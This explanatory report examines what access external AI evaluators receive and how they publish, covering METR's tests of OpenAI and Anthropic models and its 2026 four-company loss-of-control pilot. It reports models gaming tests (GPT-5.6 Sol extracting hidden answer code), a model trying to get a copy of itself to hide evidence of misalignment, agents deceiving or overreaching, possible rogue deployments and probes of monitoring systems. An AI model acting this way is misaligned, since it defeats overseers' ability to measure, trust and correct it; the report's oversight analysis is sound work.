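# Standards for what external AI evaluators should be told and how they should report

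## What external evaluators do and what they depend on

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI developer that test its models, review its safety claims or investigate its incidents. The developers concerned are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In the first half of 2023, a small group then called ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. By October 2026, the group, now called METR, had a team inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as an employee.

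There is still no settled standard for what a developer must show an external evaluator, who may cut or block the evaluator's report, or whom the evaluator must tell about a danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledged in its guidance on third-party assessment that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a frontier model's capabilities, safety properties or security by an organisation distinct from the developer. Evaluators' work now extends well beyond this definition, to how a company monitors its models and how it argues that they are safe.

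### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal nobody gave it. SecureBio works on biological risks, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their operators.

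Two evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belong to governments. Commercial firms have also started to enter the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio.

### Five kinds of work

People often use "audit" or "evaluation" for everything these organisations do, which causes confusion. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it odd that widely cited papers conflate the two. Measuring whether a model can write a working cyberattack generates a fact, while deciding whether a company's risks are acceptable requires weighing hundreds of facts. Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should produce only a small share of those facts, so the company would have to supply the rest.

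Evaluators generate facts about a model by testing it. They run it on tasks they choose, or attack its safeguards as a criminal might, and record what happens. They can test a company's defences in the same way. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks in 2026 trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

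External evaluators also review developers' own arguments. Some developers publish a risk report, which assesses the risks of their models and practices, and the evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. For its first such review, METR (2025) read Anthropic's drafts with and without redactions, then asked follow-up questions and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and verbally. A reviewer can disagree with a developer without running new tests. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. OpenAI has sometimes preferred a review of methods and evidence to outside testing, and hopes to use such reviews more where an outsider could not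 practically run the tests. The weakness of these reviews is that they rely on what the developer wrote down, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that documentation represents "intended designs rather than operational implementations".

An evaluator can also assess a whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside the participating companies could have started running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of product launches. That timing matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it.

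Some external evaluators investigate incidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigators need logs from the time of the incident because a fresh copy of the model may not repeat the behavior.

Auditing against a standard means checking conduct against a written rule, as an accountant does. It is the least developed of these activities, and whether it is possible yet is disputed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anybody to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outsiders to act more like scientists for now, forming hypotheses about risk and gathering evidence on them. Developers have promised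 verification anyway. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators should check whether companies keep their safety commitments. If Cotra is right, these evaluators will often find that the commitments are too vague to check.

### Two kinds of access

Model access is the ability to run a model. It ranges from sending ordinary queries, as any customer can, to inspecting the model's internal workings and weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Information access is the ability to see non-public documents, data and logs and to question staff. Employee-like access combines the two and is close to what the developer's own risk-assessment staff have, including internal tools and colleagues to ask.

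Evaluators need internal information as well as model access to answer some questions, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. An outsider with unlimited use of the company's best model could learn how well it writes code, but not how fast Anthropic's successive models were improving or how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

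Deep model access has uses that documents cannot replace. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A model does not always mention this suspicion in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argued that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal computations while it runs. Several groups have tried to define levels of access, partly to give such requests a common vocabulary.

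### The terms of an engagement

Every engagement has a scope, which is the set of questions, systems and dates it covers. Scope can be narrow enough to change what a favourable result means. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated at the top of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that the review was "relatively lightweight". A reader who missed that notice could easily think METR's agreement was based on an inspection.

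The remaining terms concern what happens to the findings. An evaluator with a publication right may publish without the developer's approval. A veto lets the developer stop publication, while a redaction right lets it remove non-public information before publication. Anthropic held both a veto and a redaction right over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Readers know all this from the review's redaction summary statement, a notice in which the evaluator discloses whether the developer removed anything and whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions.

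Such statements are most useful when the developer does remove material. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers that evidence was missing. A veto is worse in this respect, because outsiders can't see that a blocked report is missing. Even an unused veto may affect what an evaluator writes, and outsiders have no good way to measure that effect.

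A reporting channel is the agreed route by which a finding reaches the developer's staff, its board, a regulator, affected parties or the public. A disclosure obligation is a duty, in contract or law, to tell a named recipient a certain kind of fact by a deadline. An engagement can have a reporting channel without a disclosure obligation. For example, an evaluator reading logs might find that a model has broken into another company's computers. The evaluator may know whom to call at the developer but have no duty to warn the other company, and a confidentiality agreement may even forbid a warning.

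### What each side is afraid of

Developers have reasons to be cautious about what they share with evaluators. Anthropic has said that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum advises that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect it. Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a credential that METR used to run public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. It already had six levels of confidentiality.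 At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

Evaluators worry about being misled, because a developer chooses which documents to hand over and which staff to make available, and an outsider may not know enough to ask for what is missing. They also worry about being silenced, either by a veto or by redactions that remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both parties for this sort of reason.

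The public can check neither the company nor the evaluator. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for public reports that give a conclusion based on private evidence but leave out the facts behind it. This lets a company submit to scrutiny without revealing its secrets to competitors. But readers must trust the evaluator's judgment, and Cotra objects that nobody can then tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one.

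Members of the British Parliament ran into this problem within a month of the acceleration assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the material could accelerate other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title, answered that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December 2026. Byrne's argument seems stronger on this point, although sharing the material with a committee of politicians would increase the risk of a leak.

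### Why voluntary access makes for a weak hand

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek this way. The leading American models are closed, so evaluators can use them only through an interface that the developer controls. Outsiders can see internal documents only if the developer shares them.

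Where no law compels access, the developer decides which evaluators get it, when, on what terms, and whether they can return. If an evaluator finds something embarrassing and the developer objects to publication, the evaluator can threaten to walk away. The developer would lose some credibility if it did, but the evaluator would lose access to the systems it studies, and the developer could look for a more agreeable replacement. This can influence an evaluator that hopes to return next year even if nobody makes a threat. METR has been candid about how little leverage it has. Access can also lapse. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, pointed out that METR seemed to have had no special access since it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 the year before.

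Shlegeris sees a dilemma for evaluators when a developer refuses access. If the evaluator gives its best guess, a developer with unusually poor practices does better by staying silent. If it assumes the worst to punish secrecy, its ratings become inaccurate, and the developer can tell its own staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. Something like this happened when the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result.

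Independent funding only partly frees an evaluator from dependence on the companies it evaluates. METR is funded mainly by donations, refuses funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use significant amounts of free model usage that the companies provide. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties are partly a matter of degree, and better recusal rules could reduce the problem, but the lack of authority is harder to address because donors cannot give METR a right to continued access.

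Even a government evaluator can lose and regain access to models through other people's decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The US government dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By 3 December, a British minister could tell MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment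 (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026).

Evaluators do have something to trade. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims, and will not publish the evidence, needs a credible outsider to look at it. Public promises raise the price of shutting that outsider out, and the September refusals made the news in both countries. But this leverage depends on how much a developer cares about its reputation at the time, which may be least when a finding is most damaging. The terms of each engagement therefore matter a great deal, and four questions bring them out:

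1. What could the outsider see, of the model and of the company's records and staff?
2. Who set the scope?
3. Who controlled publication, including any cuts?
4. Who had to be told about a danger, and how soon?

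## Tests of single models before release, 2023 to 2026

In the oldest form of external evaluation, a developer gives one model shortly before launch to an outsider, who tests it and writes up the results. METR has worked this way with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. Its access has improved a great deal, but both developers have kept strong control over what it can publish.

### The 2023 pilots

METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when it received several early versions of GPT-4. It could not fine-tune them, which means training them further on a task of its choice. Fine-tuning might have made the model better at a particular dangerous task. ARC also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged all this in its system card, the document a developer publishes to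 describe a model and its tests. OpenAI had already deployed the model when it wrote there that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, although some people had come to think of it as an auditor. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its findings to affect decisions to release the models.

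Critics complained in 2024 that AI companies were hardly using external evaluators, and METR's records are consistent with this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model reports between the one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and one on GPT-4o in August 2024. METR then published more often, and by the end of April 2025 it had published seven reports in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, including the one on GPT-4o.

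### Assurances about GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, external testers got far more access and information than ARC had. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave them early versions of the model and a selection of its own test results. Organisations working on biological and cyber risks could test versions with and without safety mitigations, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought directly.

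According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating on the tests and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But a test only shows what a model did under the test's conditions, and the model might score higher with better tools or prompts. It might also have learned in training to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which would make reading that reasoning much less useful. The developer's staff, unlike outsiders, are in a position to know about such things.

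METR therefore drew up an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer. The answers made METR more confident that its capability scores and its reading of the model's reasoning were not misleading. When METR assessed a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November, many of its checks again relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that METR had not missed any technique for getting better performance from the model.

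METR's conclusions thus rested partly on statements it could do little to check. Asking for such statements is still much better than not asking, because a developer can easily keep quiet about a problem it knows of but would have to lie to deny it on a checklist.

Lucas Sato of METR said the published GPT-5 report left out details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the public one. Readers therefore know that OpenAI gave assurances, but not exactly what it promised. According to Sato, none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

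### Whose reasoning the UK institute could read

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but, unlike some other evaluators, could not read GPT-5's.

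The researchers tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They had another AI model simulate the company, its users and its tools, and gave the tested models tasks such as generating training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An AI grader flagged a few cases of possible sabotage. The researchers reviewed some of these by hand and found only false alarms.

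They also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. With reasoning off, the figures fell to 26.5% and 12.7%. The figure for GPT-5 was zero.

Souly and colleagues warned that they had less visibility into GPT-5 than into the other three models, because they could not see its reasoning and it wrote less when using tools. That zero is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was the least suspicious of the four. Both Anthropic models mentioned testing more often when they reasoned, so GPT-5's hidden reasoning may have contained mentions that the evaluators could not count. The missing reasoning also weakens the sabotage result for GPT-5, because a plan to do a job badly might appear only there. OpenAI had let several other organisations read that reasoning, so the obstacle was evidently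 not technical.

The institute also lacked information about how Anthropic's own staff used the models. It reconstructed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by inspecting the requests the tool sent. It judged the realism of its simulation against its own staff's use of Claude Code, although real records from inside an AI company would have made a better comparison. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to identify as simulated, partly because they were more sensitive than anything the institute's staff normally asked for.

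### Reviewing OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI had outsiders review its own tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Attackers could fine-tune such a model to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI could not withdraw it once released. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model itself to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that on most biological-risk benchmarks, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and that malicious fine-tuning put gpt-oss at best marginally ahead of other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

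OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such experiments. It shared records of the tests and details of its method with external reviewers over several weeks, and asked for recommendations. METR (2025) made 17, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set the scope for recommendations, which METR described as intentionally narrow. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared in October, more than two months after the model's release.

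OpenAI adopted some of its reviewers' recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting the others. By its own account, the feedback changed the final fine-tuning process. It listed the recommendations it adopted in its paper and in the document published with the model. Reporting responses to recommendations in this way would be a good practice for ordinary launch tests too, because it lets readers see whether the outside reviewers made any difference. But it can't make up for a narrow scope. If a reviewer thought OpenAI had tested for the wrong danger, that objection might never appear in a record of responses to in-scope recommendations.

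### Why OpenAI approves outside reports

OpenAI set out its policy on external testing in November 2025. The policy divides this testing into independent evaluations, reviews of method such as the one for gpt-oss, and "probing" by subject experts. For the probing, OpenAI had biologists try their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that refused nothing, then score how much the model would help a novice or an expert like themselves. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline payment, and that payment never depends on the result.

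OpenAI says it requires its approval for outside publications to protect confidential information and ensure that the facts are right. Both reasons are sensible, since an evaluator could leak internal material or misunderstand it. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the policy require written approval before any publication and do not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing it.

The excerpts also treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with any work an evaluator produces by using the model. A model stops being "non-public" once OpenAI releases it, so the evaluator can then discuss much of what it found. If OpenAI kept a model for internal use, no release would lift these restrictions. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, but that is a long time given how fast AI changes.

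An evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires. The excerpts have no exception for an evaluator that chooses to warn a regulator or a potential victim, and none requires it to warn anyone.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, and let METR read the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided a guide to setting the model up in Codex, its coding tool, and updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its assessment of whole companies. METR did not publish how long it had for the test.

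Even with this access, METR failed to get a usable measurement. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. But METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such cases:

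| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying heavily on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and also on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

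METR also took some reassurance from internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these incidents, it would probably catch worse ones. This inference seems fairly weak, since catching clumsy cheating is little evidence that monitoring would catch skilled cheating. METR recognised this problem, and wrote that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

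OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still strongly supported the exercise as a way to try out how such evaluations could work before they became formal.

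### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's terms were different in 2026, when METR worked on its September tests under an unpaid agreement to assess AI research and development. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording, which Anthropic printed in its system card. Readers of the card can't easily tell who wrote what.

The information Anthropic gave METR grew quickly over the summer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had shared only "a small amount" of additional information, and METR wanted more information, time and tests. By 1 September, when METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR used this information as its main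 evidence and its own tests to complement it.

METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to judge whether the model had any particular alignment properties or to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies.

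Anthropic left out most of these limits when it described the test to others. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), named METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators that had tested the model before release. In its *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination". That may be literally true, but the test is weak support for a claim about a threshold because it lasted only 10 days and was not meant to check one.

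Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. This does not strictly contradict the system card, since METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI, but the two documents give very different impressions.

### What a launch test misses

A launch test describes one version of a model at one moment. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September 2026, but METR (2026) published them on 9 November, four days after the fuller assessment had superseded them, and directed readers to that later work. Testing closer to the launch would make the results more current but leave the developer less time to act on them.

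The timing is a more serious problem for dangers that arise before launch. In January 2025, METR argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk because models can be dangerous before public deployment. A model that the developer's staff already use to write code and run experiments could sabotage research or break out of its test environment before launch, and a thief could steal its weights. A rule that requires outside testing before launch also never applies to a model that the company doesn't release.

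An outsider with access to a model cannot find out from it how well the company monitors it. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that developers need to ensure their models aren't simply getting better at evading the monitoring system. An evaluator could not confirm this in a traditional pre-deployment test, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

By late 2025, METR planned to assess whole companies. The GPT-5 evaluation had encouraged it to broaden its approach, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

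## The 2026 pilot assessment of four companies

METR published its first assessment of whole companies, the Frontier Risk Report, on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They gave METR more information than it had received for earlier evaluations, and they had no right to approve the public report. But METR let each company drop out partway through without the public ever hearing that it had joined.

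METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described a more ambitious original plan. METR would assess each developer separately, then combine the results to judge whether "the frontier AI industry in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

### From contract to publication

METR began by negotiating an agreement with each company. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, the assessment produced a private report on each company and a public report of over 300 pages on all four.

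Each company then answered METR's questionnaire and gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

METR next wrote the private reports. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy notice, not for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct details or add information.

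The order of these steps gave METR some protection. A company could leave silently only until it approved the first non-public fact for publication. It saw the draft after that, when it could no longer threaten a silent exit to bargain over METR's wording.

METR assessed only the risk of loss of control, and the companies' staff helped it work out the procedure. METR could use the private reports to tell each company what it had found, but in its summary of the pilot it mentions no duty to warn a regulator or anyone else about a danger. The public learned the results nine weeks after the assessment window closed.

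### What the companies supplied

METR organised its evidence around means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed). Model access helped most with assessing means. METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenge tasks, and asked the companies how they used agents in their work.

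METR relied heavily on incidents of agent misbehaviour to assess motive. These came from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, the report documents 44 incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving the people they worked for. The incidents are good evidence that such behaviour happens. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a company can report only what it notices, and one with weak monitoring might have had little to report.

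The question of opportunity depended most on internal information. METR asked the companies about their monitoring systems, their models' architecture, and cases in which a model's written reasoning had been misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded from the answers that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. This was reassuring because a monitor that reads the chain of thought then has a good chance of catching a complicated plan.

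The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which does not rule out their having done so by accident. METR used four benchmarks to test how well models performed without written reasoning, but it had to rely much more on the companies' word about how they had trained the models.

Some of the companies' answers were vague. Secure AI Now quotes Anthropic as reporting that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, and Google as reporting AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code". OpenAI described AI assistance as "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows". None of these answers contains a figure that METR could compare with a later one to see how fast the companies' use of AI was changing.

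The companies could also ask METR to anonymize facts about them. If METR reported a weakness at an unnamed company, readers would not know whose safeguards to worry about. It was also partly unclear which models METR had tested. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, pointed out that METR did not say whether it had tested Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model. Readers therefore had to trust that each company had handed over its strongest model, and METR may have had to trust the companies on this too.

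Anthropic went further than the others. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside the company trying to get past the system that monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the pilot, but METR included the findings. Rein found several weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within a day.

METR therefore had more detailed evidence about monitoring failures at Anthropic than at the other three companies. A careless reader could conclude that Anthropic had the worst defences, when it had only allowed closer inspection. 80,000 Hours warned its viewers against this mistake. If enough readers make it anyway, companies will have a reason to refuse close inspection.

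### The main conclusion

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

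### What a silent exit would hide

METR's summary describes how companies could leave silently but doesn't state whether any did. Readers can therefore infer from the four names on the report only that at least four companies took part. If six had started and the two with the most damaging private reports had left, the public report could have looked the same.

Readers cannot infer much from a missing name either. A developer may be absent because METR never invited it, because it refused, or because it joined and left. Amazon has also worked with METR on pilot assessments, but METR's website gives no dates or details, so this does not show that Amazon joined this pilot and dropped out. Leaks are unlikely to settle such questions, because METR can keep even a developer's identity from staff who are not directly involved.

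METR could have announced that no company had left, if that was true, but then silence after the next round would lead readers to guess that one had. To keep exits private, METR has to say nothing whether or not a company leaves.

A company might also leave for reasons unrelated to safety, such as worry about leaks or finding that the exercise took too much staff time. So proof that a company had left would not show that METR had found something terrible there. Still, a company with an embarrassing private report had more reason to leave than one with a flattering report, and readers should allow for this.

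This problem does little to weaken the alarming part of METR's conclusion. METR found that small rogue deployments were plausible even among companies that stayed to the end. If others had left because they looked worse, including them would have strengthened the finding.

The reassuring finding, that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment, is harder to generalize. METR's evidence for it came from companies that had agreed to an outside examination and then allowed the results to be published. Companies that left or never joined might have had weaker monitoring or less interest in investigating strange behaviour. The finding is reasonable evidence about the four participants, but it does not establish an upper limit on the risk from the whole industry, which METR had originally hoped to assess.

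Like a veto, the option could have influenced the report without anyone using it, because METR had to keep each company willing to continue until that company approved its disclosures.

### Redactions and restraint

Each company could remove any non-public information about itself from the report. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this was a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those redactions.

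According to the report's redaction summary statement, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. This is useful for understanding METR's reasoning, but it doesn't tell readers how much the companies removed. It also doesn't cover details that matter only to other questions. For example, a reader who wants to know whether one company's security was adequate might care a great deal about a detail that made no difference to METR's overall view of rogue deployments.

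Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, later argued for a higher standard, under which outside scientists could read an evaluator's evidence and form their own views. The pilot's redaction rule fell short of this because it did more to preserve the support for METR's conclusions than the information a reader would need to disagree with them. Under its later terms, METR could at least disclose whether a company had used its redaction rights.

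METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It gave the silent exit as an example of a design choice. As an example of a smaller decision, it said it had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It had also held back some unflattering claims and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

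METR wrote that the claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and a careful author would cut most claims of that kind anyway. This is a narrower admission than suppressing criticism to preserve its relationships, which is how a reader who commented on the summary understood it. But METR did not say whether it had been equally strict with weak claims that were favourable to a company. If it was stricter with the unfavourable ones, the report somewhat favours the companies even if every sentence in it is true.

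The lack of comparisons is probably a greater loss. A regulator deciding where to look first would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards, and a company that feared coming last would have a reason to improve. METR was in a much better position to compare the companies than 80,000 Hours, which did attempt one comparison. 80,000 Hours said that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but might not yet have adopted it, and that it knew of no such protection at Meta.

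However, METR had better evidence about some of the four companies than others. A ranking by number of weaknesses found could have put Anthropic last because Rein spent three weeks there. METR's caution was therefore reasonable in the first round, but it would be harder to justify if every company allowed the same kind of inspection.

### The case for accepting these terms

METR stood by its conclusions and defended the pilot, saying it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in any of its earlier engagements. The pilot's terms also compare well with those for some later publications. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

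The information was also useful. METR told its supporters that the depth of access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. If the agreement had been stricter and only one company had signed it, the process would have been cleaner but would have produced much less knowledge. METR would also have learned less about how to run an assessment on this scale, which nobody had done before.

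This is a good argument for running the pilot, but a weaker one for the silent exit. The exit presumably made it easier for companies to agree to a process with no established template, since they could not know in advance what METR would find or how it would write it up. But METR says it offered the exit, and does not say that any company insisted on it. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether all four would have joined without it.

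Secure AI Now blames the voluntary arrangement, not METR, for these limits, and wants Congress to require "what METR had to ask for". A law could stop companies from withdrawing without the public knowing. It would be less effective at getting candid answers, because a company that takes part unwillingly may tell an evaluator only what the law requires. Anthropic went beyond the pilot's requirements when it let Rein attack its monitoring system, and a legal duty seems unlikely to produce the same enthusiasm.

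METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It said future assessments, whoever ran them, should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. METR planned another round for late 2026, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise that ran from August to October.

The case for letting companies leave silently weakens when the assessment is repeated. Companies that have been through it once know roughly what to expect, so they need less protection from surprises. Readers will also notice if a company named in one report is missing from the next, although they won't know whether it left or never joined. A better rule would let companies withdraw freely until METR receives access to their models, and let METR name every company that goes past that point. Companies could still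 back out of a process they disliked, but they could no longer wait to see METR's findings before deciding whether to be named.

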